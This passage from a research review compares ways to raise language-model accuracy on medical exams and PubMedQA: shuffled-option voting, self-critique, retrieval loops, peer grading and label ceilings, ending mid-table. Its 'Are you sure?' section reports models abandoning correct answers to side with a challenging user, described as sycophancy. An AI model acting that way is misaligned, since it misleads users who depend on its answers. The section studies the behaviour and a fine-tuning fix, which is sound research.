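Microsoft researchers then showed that a general model could overtake Med-PaLM 2 through prompting alone. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, called their method Medprompt and ran it on GPT-4, with no additional medical training. It needs some preparation. GPT-4 first writes a chain-of-thought and an answer for each question in a training set, and a program throws away every case in which the answer is wrong. For each test question, the method then works as follows:

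1. A program finds the five most similar training questions. It does this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. Those five questions go into the prompt, along with the reasoning GPT-4 wrote for them.
3. The program shuffles the answer options of the test question, and GPT-4 reasons and answers.
4. The third step runs five times with freshly shuffled options, and the option chosen most often is the final answer.

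The vote has to count answers by their text rather than their letter, because on the calcium question "B" may be cancer in one run and sarcoidosis in the next. If a model tends to pick B when it is unsure, shuffling spreads that bias across different diagnoses, so it tends to cancel out. Shuffling also varies the reasoning more than temperature alone does.

Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, where GPT-4 had scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and direct answering. Nori and colleagues ran an ablation study, adding the components one at a time to measure what each contributed. Worked examples added 2.2 points, chain-of-thought 3.4 and the shuffled vote another 2.2. The vote raised accuracy from about 88%, removing roughly 18% of the remaining errors. Increasing the number of votes from 5 to 11 and the number of examples from 5 to 20 raised accuracy to 90.6%. Even if the extra votes produced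 all of that last 0.4 points, they more than doubled the computation per question for about five more correct answers.

These shares depend on the order in which the components were added, as Nori and colleagues warn. Voting needs samples that differ, and reasoning is a large source of differences. Voting over Vicuna's direct answers added 0.1 points, so if the Medprompt study had added voting before chain-of-thought, it might have attributed less of the gain to voting and more to chain-of-thought. A fairer method would average each component's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of components, and Nori and colleagues left this for later work.

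The share of the gain credited to chain-of-thought also depends on who wrote the reasoning in the examples. With five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when clinical experts had written the reasoning and 86.9% when GPT-4 had. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 2.2-point gain from the shuffled vote. That gain combines the effects of repeated sampling and shuffling, which the ablation does not separate.

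### Open models

Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMedLM*, applied nearly the same method to Yi 34B, an open model, using examples whose reasoning was written by GPT-4, a stronger model. The last step was again a vote over five answers with shuffled options, at a temperature of 0.4. This vote raised accuracy from 69.5% to 72.6% on MedQA, from 65.7% to 68.3% on MedMCQA, and from 78.7% to 81.6% on nine medical and biological subjects from MMLU.

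The largest gain was on PubMedQA, from 72.4% to 77.3%. Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 had both lost accuracy on that benchmark, but the Google teams compared the vote with a direct answer, while Maharjan and colleagues compared it with a single reasoned answer.

Their results on the MMLU subjects also show that the components interact. Adding chain-of-thought to randomly chosen examples lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.2%. Replacing those examples with ones similar to the test question then raised it to 78.7%. Testing only the first change would have suggested that chain-of-thought lowers accuracy.

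### What studies from 2026 have found

Newer experiments have mostly found that voting helps less, with some large exceptions among small models. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* tests Google's open Gemma 3 models and their medical offshoot, MedGemma, on PubMedQA questions with the abstract supplied. It compares direct answering, a single chain-of-thought and a vote. MedGemma 4B scored 73.1% directly, 56.2% with a single chain-of-thought and 74.3% with the vote. The vote therefore gained 18.1 points over the single chain-of-thought but only 1.2 points over the direct answer. With the larger MedGemma 27B, the vote scored 75.2%, 2.2 points below a single chain-of-thought. The general Gemma models with 4 and 27 billion parameters improved with a single chain-of-thought and again with the vote. The smaller one went from 60.3% to 64.7% with a single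 chain-of-thought and to 70.1% with the vote.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave MedGemma 4B 1,000 MedMCQA questions with the options in four orders, used greedy decoding each time, and took a vote over the answers. A single order scored 45.1% on average and the vote scored 49.0%. This model was an unusually good candidate for voting across orders, because reordering the options changed its answer 59.1% of the time. Picking the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, without having it generate any text, took less computation and scored higher, at 51.8% on the full set of 4,183 questions.

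Chain-of-thought lowered MedGemma 4B's accuracy on the full set from 47.6% to 41.9%. Outputs were limited to 256 tokens and unreadable answers counted as wrong, so part of that drop may come from reasoning that was cut off.

The most direct test on recent models is in radiology. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared one greedy answer with a vote for eight models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The vote used 20 samples for most models, 5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3 for DeepSeek-R1. Voting raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0%, a gain of between one and two questions per model. When the models could also read retrieved reference material, it raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.2%. Wrong answers that could plausibly harm a patient fell only from 9.4% to 9.1%.

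Voting could change little because each model's samples mostly agreed. On a scale where 100% means that every sample chose the same option, the models averaged 96.7%. Wind and colleagues also tried voting among three different models, which was on average less accurate than using the best of the three alone.

There is less evidence outside multiple choice, and it is less favourable to voting. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) reports that voting raised accuracy on PubMedQA from 65.6% to 67.9%, but that on CareQA, where the answers were open-ended, it did worse than every other method compared, including the plain baseline. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system ranked candidate diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, and a three-sample vote decided which came first. The right disease came first for 35.3% of patients without the vote and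 34.9% with it. An earlier trial with ten candidate diseases per patient had suggested a gain of 4.3 points in one group of patients, but the gain disappeared with 30 candidates.

Counting votes may also discard good reasoning when most samples give a different answer. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MedCoast*, trained a small model to score reasoning and used it to pick one answer from several. On multiple-choice questions from sets outside the scorer's training data, Qwen3-8B scored 60.1% with this method and 53.7% with voting under the same token limit. The gain was not reliable, since on sets the scorer had trained on, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.0% with the scorer and 57.3% with voting. Unlike voting, the method also needs training data, roughly 103,000 questions.

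### The size of the gain at different levels of accuracy

MedQA has the most results comparing a vote with one reasoned answer from the same model. The first six rows below come from Liévin and colleagues, the Yi row from Maharjan and colleagues, and the GPT-4 row from Nori and colleagues. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that the vote removed.

| Model | Votes | One reasoned answer | Vote | Gain in points | Errors removed |
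|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100 | 34.1% | 37.6% | 3.5 | 5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 100 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 6.7 | 11% |
| Vicuna 1.3 33B | 12 | 49.2% | 52.2% | 3.0 | 6% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 100 | 50.8% | 50.4% | −0.4 | None |
| Codex | 100 | 56.2% | 60.2% | 4.0 | 9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 50 | 57.4% | 62.5% | 5.1 | 12% |
| Yi 34B | 5, shuffled | 69.5% | 72.6% | 3.1 | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 5, shuffled | About 88% | 90.2% | 2.2 | 18% |

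The median gain is 3.3 points. A score near 60% on 1,273 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so any single row is weak evidence, but seven of the eight models improved.

As models improve, the gain from voting shows no clear trend between 34% and 57% accuracy and falls only in the last two rows. It falls there because fewer errors were left to remove; voting removed a larger share of GPT-4's errors than of any other model's. The Yi and GPT-4 rows are not strictly comparable with the rest because they used shuffled options and far fewer votes.

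Wind and colleagues' radiology result is less encouraging. Their models started at 79.3% accuracy, well below GPT-4's level on MedQA, and voting removed only about 3% of their errors, probably because the models' samples rarely disagreed.

Voting has little room to improve the highest MedQA scores. o1 scored 96.5%, which means it got about 45 of the 1,273 questions wrong. If voting removed 3% to 18% of those errors, it would add one to eight correct answers, or 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. A model that already reasons at length before answering may gain even less.

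## How much has self-critique changed accuracy, with and without outside evidence?

In the most direct medical test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reviewed their own answers without outside help, and accuracy rose or fell by at most two points. Reported gains reach 18 points for systems that add retrieved text, extra training or other models, but most of those systems changed several things at once, so critique may account for only a small part of the gain.

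### The dispute over intrinsic self-correction

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains on reasoning tasks. In 2023, Huang and colleagues re-examined those gains on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. They prompted the model separately to answer each question, review its answer and revise it.

Several early gains relied on the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the models never changed a correct answer. With the key, GPT-4's score on HotpotQA rose from 49% to 59%. When the models had to decide on their own whether to change an answer, none improved on any dataset. On GSM8K, GPT-4 was 4.0 points below its starting score after one round of revision and 6.5 points below it after two, while Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then to 36.5%.

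Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own answers. After two rounds of self-critique, GPT-3.5 had kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. It changed more answers on CommonsenseQA. The wrong options there often have some connection to the question, so a request to look for mistakes may push the model towards one of them. The same could happen with medical exams, because their writers try to make wrong options plausible.

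They also objected that earlier comparisons allowed self-correction more model calls than the methods it was compared with. To show this, they tested debate, in which three copies of ChatGPT read each other's answers and revise their own. A single answer scored 76.7% on GSM8K. Debate scored 83.2% with six responses per problem and 83.0% with nine, but a majority vote did better with the same number of responses, scoring 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. The gain from debate probably came from having more answers rather than from the discussion.

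A poor first prompt can also make revision look effective. Madaan and colleagues asked models to write text containing a list of given concepts, but their feedback prompt explained the task better than their first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues reran the test with the same prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in one call, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

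*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) argues that the review prompts in these experiments were unfair, because a model that reads "find problems with your answer" may take it as a hint that the answer is wrong. The paper compares three wordings of the review prompt on four models at a temperature of zero. The table gives average accuracy over all the questions in up to six sets.

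| Model | First answer | Told to find problems | Asked if correct or incorrect | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

The neutral prompt asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer. With this prompt, three models that had lost accuracy gained it instead, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The gains also varied by dataset. GPT-3.5 answered 16 more questions correctly out of 100 on HotpotQA, but only one more out of 1,221 on CommonsenseQA.

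Temperature matters because the reviewer's verdict is also generated text. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to approving a right answer. Greedy decoding always approves it, while sampling at a temperature of 1 rejects it one time in ten. Sampling also rejects some wrong answers that greedy decoding would approve, but an accurate model has fewer of those. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which usually gave its verdict before its reasons, did worse at self-correction as the temperature rose. Temperature made little difference to GPT-4, which usually gave its reasons first.

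One of their smaller experiments suggests that revision can help by making a model reason. GPT-3.5 scored 75.4% on CommonsenseQA when it answered without written reasoning. It scored 75.9% both after a review that reasoned before giving its verdict and with a single chain-of-thought answer. In a study that starts from direct answers, a gain attributed to self-critique could therefore be one that ordinary reasoning would have produced.

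The reply shows that intrinsic self-correction need not lower accuracy, but the method still doesn't look efficient. Neutral revision took three calls and added 0.3 points to GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K. In Huang and colleagues' test of an earlier version of GPT-3.5, a vote over three answers added 5.8 points.

### "Are you sure?"

Other experiments show that a hint can easily make a model change its answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models questions from seven classification tasks, including science, law and logical fallacies. A simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, and the model either confirmed or changed it. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

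How far accuracy fell depended on the phrase. After "Are you sure?", models changed 27% of their answers and accuracy fell by 8 points. After "I don't think so, are you sure?", they changed 57% and accuracy fell by 23 points, although the extra words contain no information about the question. Laban and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. Fine-tuning an open model on artificial conversations of this kind removed about 60% of the drop in accuracy.

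All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so their changes were not random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3. But because about 88% of its first answers were right, it needed a ratio of more than 7 to break even, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points.

A review prompt is milder than a user's disagreement, but both reach the model as a new message after its answer, and both can imply that the answer contains an error.

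### What newer models can check

More recent experiments have found large gains as well as losses, depending on the task. In Zhang's tests of open-weight models, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ's yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy on BoolQ even though it corrected 122 wrong answers, because it also changed 159 correct answers to wrong ones.

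Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, propose that revision works best when the model can check an answer against explicit conditions. Their clearest example is SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check clause by clause. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any correct answer wrong, and raised DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%.

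Revision helped the same models less on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a difficult reasoning test. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained about 4 and 6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of the questions but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 13.25%, and Mistral Large's accuracy also fell slightly. Across BBEH tasks, revision helped more where two language models had rated the answers as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). This correlation is suggestive at best because it relies on model-generated ratings.

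Accuracy gains on very hard questions may not reflect better reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0% after self-critique. It changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 17% of its wrong answers. If the questions had five options each, blind guessing would also score 20%, so a model could get this improvement by changing many of its answers at random.

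Medical exam questions fall between these cases. A reviewer can check whether a diagnosis explains every finding in the question, as with the hormone level in the calcium example, but it has no similar way to check a fact it has learned incorrectly, such as which drug is safe in pregnancy.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their own medical answers

Zhan and colleagues ran their loop of up to ten review rounds on three medical question sets. In each round, the model received only the question, its previous answer and its previous reasoning.

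| Question set | Model | First answer | After review | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273) | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 88.8% | About +13 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% | 76.0% | About +15 |
| HEAD-QA (244) | GPT-4o | 91.4% | 90.6% | −2 |
| HEAD-QA | GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0 |
| PubMedQA (500) | GPT-4o | 70.8% | 69.0% | −9 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 69.6% | −10 |

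The gains and losses nearly cancel out. Over all 2,017 questions, GPT-4o had a net gain of about two correct answers, and GPT-4o-mini about five. Changes this small could be due to chance.

Further rounds did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed about the same across rounds, partly because it had accepted more than 85% of its answers at the first review. GPT-4o-mini revised more often, and its accuracy on MedQA rose and fell between rounds, so the result depended on when it stopped. Both models used the most rounds on MedQA and the fewest on PubMedQA.

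The paper doesn't report how many answers each model corrected or made wrong, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate gives a lower limit on how many of its own mistakes it missed. On PubMedQA, 146 of its first answers were wrong, and it sent fewer than 75 answers, right or wrong, back for revision, so it must have approved at least 72 of the 146 wrong answers (about half) at the first review.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that the review may rationalise the first answer: once the model has settled on an interpretation, it generates reasons to support it, much as people do under confirmation bias. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It fits the wrong answers that GPT-4o approved, but so does the simpler explanation that the model lacked the knowledge to detect the mistakes. Rationalisation also can't explain the losses in accuracy, because a model that always defended its first answer would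 score the same after review. GPT-4o had nine fewer right answers on PubMedQA after review, so it must have abandoned at least nine that were right.

Researchers could test for rationalisation by having the model review the same reasoning twice, presented once as its own and once as a colleague's. If it caught more errors in the colleague's version, commitment to its own answer would be part of the problem. If it missed the same errors both times, a lack of knowledge would be the more likely cause.

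The wording of the review prompt may also have limited the models' accuracy. It gave separate instructions for correct and faulty answers, much like the "correct or incorrect" wording that lowered average accuracy for three of the four models Liu and colleagues tested. With a neutral prompt, the models might have changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, though that study's results suggest an improvement of only a few points.

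The experiment did not include voting. On MedQA, voting has typically added about 3 points to the accuracy of a single chain-of-thought answer, compared with the 1.0 and 1.2 points that review added here. However, GPT-4o needed only two calls to answer and review most questions.

### Searching again after an unsupported answer

A model that reviews its answer from memory relies on the same knowledge that produced the answer. Retrieval-augmented generation adds outside evidence by searching a collection of documents, such as medical textbooks, and putting the most relevant passages into the prompt. If missing knowledge limits self-critique, access to good sources should make the review more accurate.

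Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-MedRAG*, built a loop around this idea:

1. Two search programs look for passages. One matches words, and the other compares embeddings to match meaning.
2. A formula combines the two rankings. Each passage scores 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) in each list, and the program adds the scores.
3. DeepSeek reads the best passages and writes an answer with a supporting explanation.
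4. A separate, smaller model compares every statement in the explanation with the passages and marks it as supported or unsupported.
5. If at least 70% of the statements have support, the answer stands. Otherwise the program adds the unsupported statements to the search query and returns to step 1.

With the loop, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.3% on MedQA and from 69.1% to 79.8% on PubMedQA. The baseline was the same system with one search and no checker.

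These gains can't all be attributed to critique, because each extra round also retrieved new passages and tried the question again. The checker was also a different model from the one that answered, so this isn't strictly self-critique. To isolate the checker's effect, Ryan and colleagues would have needed a version that searched and answered again without it. They swapped the checker for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 82.9% and 78.8%. They take the small difference as a sign that iteration matters more than the choice of checker.

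The checker can also pass a wrong answer, because it tests whether textbook passages support the statements in the explanation. On the calcium question, a draft that wrongly chose cancer could state that bone metastases raise calcium and that cancer causes fatigue, and textbook passages would support both statements. Only a statement about the hormone level would expose the mistake, and the explanation could omit that statement, or include it and still pass the 70% threshold.

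There are also reasons to doubt these numbers. DeepSeek scored only 42% to 43% on MedQA with either search program alone, but reportedly reached 80% with both. Adding a second ranking shouldn't make so much difference, and Ryan and colleagues give no score without retrieval to help explain it. Their chart shows MedQA accuracy reaching 86.1% in the second round, higher than the final 83.3% in their table. They also took the PubMedQA questions from the artificial part of that set and removed every question whose answer was "maybe", so the PubMedQA scores aren't comparable with those of other studies.

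### Repeated search without critique

i-MedRAG gives a sense of how much repeated searching can do without self-critique, because the model doesn't answer the exam question until the searching is finished. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a model break an exam question into smaller queries. For the calcium question, a first query might be what raises both calcium and parathyroid hormone. The system looks up passages for each query, and the model writes short answers that inform the next round of queries. After a set number of rounds, the model answers the exam question.

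| Model and question set | Chain-of-thought, no search | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 65.0% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 64.7% | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-3.5, medical parts of MMLU | 72.9% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical parts of MMLU | 77.2% | 78.1% | 78.4% |

On MedQA, repeated searches added 3.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 7.1 for Llama beyond a single search. (The paper's text gives Llama a higher score, 75.0%.) The GPT-3.5 gain is close to the 3.3 points Self-MedRAG added with a checker. The models and baselines differ too much for a direct comparison, but a gain of that size doesn't require a checker.

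On MMLU, the extra searches added only 0.4 points. Xiong and colleagues attribute this small gain to MMLU's simpler questions, which often need just one fact. A MedQA question may require the model to work out a diagnosis before it can look up the treatment, so a search based on the original wording would miss the relevant passage.

The retrieved documents may not account for all of i-MedRAG's gain. Writing and answering smaller questions is a form of step-by-step reasoning, and the model makes many more calls than it does with one search. The main results don't include a version that answers the follow-up questions from memory or a vote with the same number of calls, either of which would separate the effect of the documents from that of the extra computation.

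*RAR²* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to improve the search with less computation. The model reasons about what knowledge a question requires, and the program uses that reasoning as the search query. With Qwen2.5-7B and no extra training, accuracy on MedQA was 57.8% without retrieval, 54.2% with a single search using the plain question, 62.8% with i-MedRAG, and 64.9% with RAR². For this model, the choice of search query affected accuracy more than the decision to search.

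They then trained the model on pairs of its own outputs, one that had led to a right answer and one that hadn't, to make outputs like the first more likely. Training raised MedQA accuracy from 64.9% to 76.4%. The training questions also came from MedQA, but average accuracy over all six test sets rose too, from 54.3% to 60.5%.

Finally, Xu and colleagues tested whether the system improved with more work per question. In the parallel version, the model wrote up to eight lines of reasoning independently, and the program joined them into one long query. In the iterative version, the model wrote one line of reasoning, read the passages it led to, and wrote another, up to eight times. Accuracy tended to rise in both versions, but the iterative one gained at most about 2 points on MedQA and MedBullets, or about six questions on MedBullets. Training had added 11.5 points on MedQA, so most of the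 improvement there came from training rather than extra rounds. The iterative version had no critique step, although the model could correct its earlier reasoning after reading the passages.

### Training a model to reflect

Researchers can train a model to question itself while it answers, instead of adding a review prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *MedReflect*, using training examples that contain a mistake, a question about the mistake, an answer to that question and a correction.

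Qwen2.5-32B produced the examples. For some, it answered exam questions from MedMCQA's training set several times each. The program kept the wrong answers and found the sentence where each went wrong. After being told that it had made a mistake, the model wrote and answered a question about the knowledge it needed. The researchers kept the example only if this reflection led to the official answer in at least 80% of repeated trials. They built other examples from doctor-patient conversations by hiding medical terms and having the model fill them in.

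They then fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 examples and tested what happened when they left parts out.

| Training | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0% |
| Mistake and correction only | 57.3% |
| With the reflective answer but not the question | 61.8% |
| With the reflective question but not the answer | 63.7% |
| With both | 75.5% |

This is a better test than most because all four trained versions used the same 2,000 examples. Fine-tuning on mistakes and corrections added almost nothing, while the reflections added 18.2 points. The method also needs no retrieval or second model when answering.

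But the reflections came from a model more than four times as large, and the researchers used the official answers to select the good ones. The smaller model may have learned from the larger one's knowledge and style of reasoning, and it also learned to write more before answering. A fair control would train the smaller model on ordinary explanations from the same 32B model, of the same length and selected just as carefully. When the MedReflect researchers replaced reflective examples with ordinary correct ones, accuracy generally fell, but the two kinds may have differed in length or detail.

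The training examples also make it hard to count real corrections. They all begin with a mistake, so the model may have learned to write a wrong draft it would otherwise have avoided and then "correct" it. The paper reports only final accuracy, but testing whether the model catches its own errors would require comparing its draft answers with its final ones.

A gain this large is also possible without reflection. RAR² started from the same 7B model and reached 76.4% on MedQA using retrieval and training that did not teach it to criticise answers. *MedReflect* reports 75.5% for its 7B model and 72.7% for Qwen2.5-72B without further training, which suggests that any good medical fine-tuning could have improved the smaller model a lot.

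### Models that grade each other

One model might catch mistakes that another misses in its own answers. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested this with five open models: DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and GPT-oss-20B. Each model on a panel answered the question with written reasoning, then graded every answer, including its own, from 0 to 5 for correctness and quality of reasoning. The panel selected the answer with the highest combined grade. No model revised its answer, so the panel could only choose among the original ones.

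The table compares peer review with a vote by the same panel and with the panel's best member. Scores are averages over MedQA, PubMedQA and the 244 HEAD-QA questions.

| Panel | Best member alone | Vote | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 77.7% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek, Llama, Phi-4, GPT-oss | 77.7% | 76.1% | 82.0% |
| Llama, Phi-4, GPT-oss | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek, Llama, Phi-4 | 76.2% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
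| Qwen, Llama, Phi-4 | 76.2% | 74.3% | 73.7% |

The paper's main result is 82.0% accuracy with peer review, against 78.8% for the best vote. But the researchers tried every combination of models on the test questions and picked the winner afterwards, which favours panels that scored well by chance. The panel of all five models avoids this problem, and in that panel peer review beat the vote by 6.0 points and the best single model by 3.7.

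The vote was a weak baseline because it gave DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which got only 31% of MedQA questions right, the same weight as GPT-oss-20B, which got 79%. Peer review can correct this simply by identifying which models are better. The average grade a model received correlated strongly with its accuracy (0.91, though over only five models). A vote weighted by each model's accuracy on practice questions might achieve much of the same benefit without any reviews.

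The panel of five also beat GPT-oss-20B, so recognising the best model can't explain the whole gain. Much of that advantage came from PubMedQA, where peer review scored 77.4%, Llama 75.4% and GPT-oss-20B 70.6%. On MedQA, peer review scored 2.7 points higher than GPT-oss-20B alone.

The last two rows of the table are less encouraging. Zhan, Zhou and Zhang report four panels without GPT-oss-20B, and none beat Phi-4 alone. One did slightly worse than a vote. The benefit seems to depend on having at least one strong model to write answers, grade them or both, but the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

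Models' preference for their own answers seems to have contributed little to the good results. When no model graded its own answers, the panel of five scored 81.0% instead of 81.4%. Without GPT-oss-20B, however, removing the self-grades lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 3.2 points. This may be because a panel of three then has only two judges for each answer, or because Phi-4 judged its own answers more accurately than the weaker models judged them.

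Peer review with five models takes 30 calls per question, five to answer and 25 to grade, while the vote took only five. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the debate experiments, where debate's advantage disappeared once voting used as many responses. A fairer comparison would take a vote over 30 answers from GPT-oss-20B. If voting raised its MedQA accuracy by 3 points, a typical gain in other models, it would reach about 82%, matching the panel of five.

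## Why do the methods act differently on exam questions and on questions about research abstracts?

An exam question mainly tests what a model remembers, while a PubMedQA question supplies most of a research abstract and mainly tests how well the model reads it. Because the evidence is in the prompt, the model's first answers are often about as accurate as the answer key allows, so revision can fix few mistakes and could make many right answers wrong. Voting has a poor record on PubMedQA for a different reason, which is that the experiments that found a loss in accuracy had also changed the prompt.

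### Reading an abstract

One question in PubMedQA is whether statins reduce irregular heartbeat after heart surgery. The abstract reports a rate of 16% with statins and 33% without, and describes the difference as significant, so it takes little medical knowledge to answer yes. Jin and colleagues examined a sample of 200 questions and found that 75.5% of the abstracts included a written interpretation of the numbers, as this one did, while 21% gave only the numbers.

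Choosing between yes, no and maybe can be harder than understanding the study. "Maybe" fits almost any research question, because a treatment that helps most patients will fail some. Jin and colleagues therefore adopted a convention that the answer is "yes" if the treated and untreated groups differ significantly and "no" if they don't. "Maybe" is right only if the paper describes conditions under which the answer changes, or if the question covers several things with different answers. Under these rules, 33.8% of the answers are "no", 11.0% are "maybe" and the rest are "yes". A careful reader might answer "maybe" because a trial was small, but that answer would usually be counted as wrong.

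Some labels are debatable even under the convention. One question is whether follow-up recommendations after an abnormal cervical smear influence patients' adherence. According to the abstract, adherence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of follow-up, but up to three reminders improved it substantially. The official answer is "no", although "maybe" seems defensible.

### How high can a score go?

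Two medical students labelled the questions, one with access to the paper's conclusion and the other with only what a model sees. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any question they could not settle. The student who saw the conclusion matched the final labels 90.4% of the time, and the other matched them 78.0% of the time. So even a reader who knows what the researchers concluded may choose the wrong one of the three answers, and a reader who has only the results must also guess the conclusion.

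Researchers disagree about how many labels are wrong. Jin and colleagues put the error rate as low as 1%. They multiplied the two students' error rates, 9.6% and 22%, and halved the result, since a wrong label survives only if both make the same mistake. But this treats their errors as independent, and a confusing abstract could easily mislead both. In the Med-PaLM 2 paper, Singhal and colleagues thought label noise accounted for most of the errors strong models still make, citing the 78% human score.

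Jin and colleagues call that score a lower bound on human performance because it comes from one person working alone. Some models have since passed it, though not by much. In Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 93.3% on MedQA and 80.0% on PubMedQA, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.6% and 75.8%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.1% and 82.2% in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). BioMistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 51.1% on MedQA and 77.7% on PubMedQA. It is more than 40 points behind the other three models on MedQA but within 5 points of each on PubMedQA. This suggests that PubMedQA has a practical ceiling somewhere above 80%, which could come from wrong labels or from abstracts that don't settle the question.

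Such a ceiling makes revision much less worthwhile. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 70.8% on PubMedQA before it reviewed its answers. If the practical limit is 82%, a review can recover only about 11 of the 29 points that GPT-4o lost. Recovering 30% of those 11 points would add 3.4 points, and changing just 5% of the right answers to wrong ones would cancel the gain. Without the ceiling, recovering 30% of all the lost points would add 8.8 points.

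Voting can't fix these errors either, because most samples will agree on the natural reading of the abstract even where the label contradicts it.

### Was it the vote or the prompt?

Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 were both less accurate on PubMedQA when they answered by a vote over chains of thought than when they answered directly. For Med-PaLM 2, the loss disappeared when Singhal and colleagues used a prompt they had tuned on development questions.

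The tuned prompt contained no chain-of-thought. For each test question, it included three examples picked at random from the training questions, and it explained when "maybe" is the right answer. With this prompt, an 11-sample vote scored two points higher than a single run. The gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that voting itself hurts performance. On PubMedQA, voting also helped Codex and Yi 34B compared with a single reasoned answer.

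The original reasoning prompt used three fixed examples, all with the answer "no", which is right for only about a third of the questions. Their explanations read like the papers' conclusions, with few steps leading from the results to the answer. The reasoning, the lopsided examples and the missing definition of "maybe" could each have contributed to Med-PaLM 2's loss. Adding examples can lower accuracy, as Sadanandan and Behzadan found with MedGemma.

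### Making a model keep thinking

In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, the source of the Gemma and MedGemma voting results, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also tested longer reasoning, both with the abstract and without it. The five models were Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters and MedGemma 4B and 27B. Besides direct answering, a single chain-of-thought and a vote over five samples at a temperature of 0.7, the researchers tried a method that forces the model to continue reflecting:

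1. The model reasons and answers, using the same prompt as for ordinary chain-of-thought.
2. If the reasoning has reached a minimum length, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the model receives the question and all its reasoning so far. The new prompt tells it to verify its logic, consider other interpretations and look for diagnoses it may have missed.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the combined reasoning is long enough, and the last response supplies the final answer.

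The minimum length was 128, 256, 512, 768 or 1,024 tokens, and the researchers estimated token counts by counting words. The method resembles self-refinement, except that the model cannot stop early by accepting its answer. MedGemma 27B needed about four rounds on average to reach 1,024 tokens, and Gemma 3 1B needed about seven.

The first table shows accuracy on 1,000 PubMedQA questions with the abstract supplied. The margin of error is about 2.9 points either way.

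| Model | Direct | One chain-of-thought | Vote over 5 | Reflection, 128 tokens | Reflection, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
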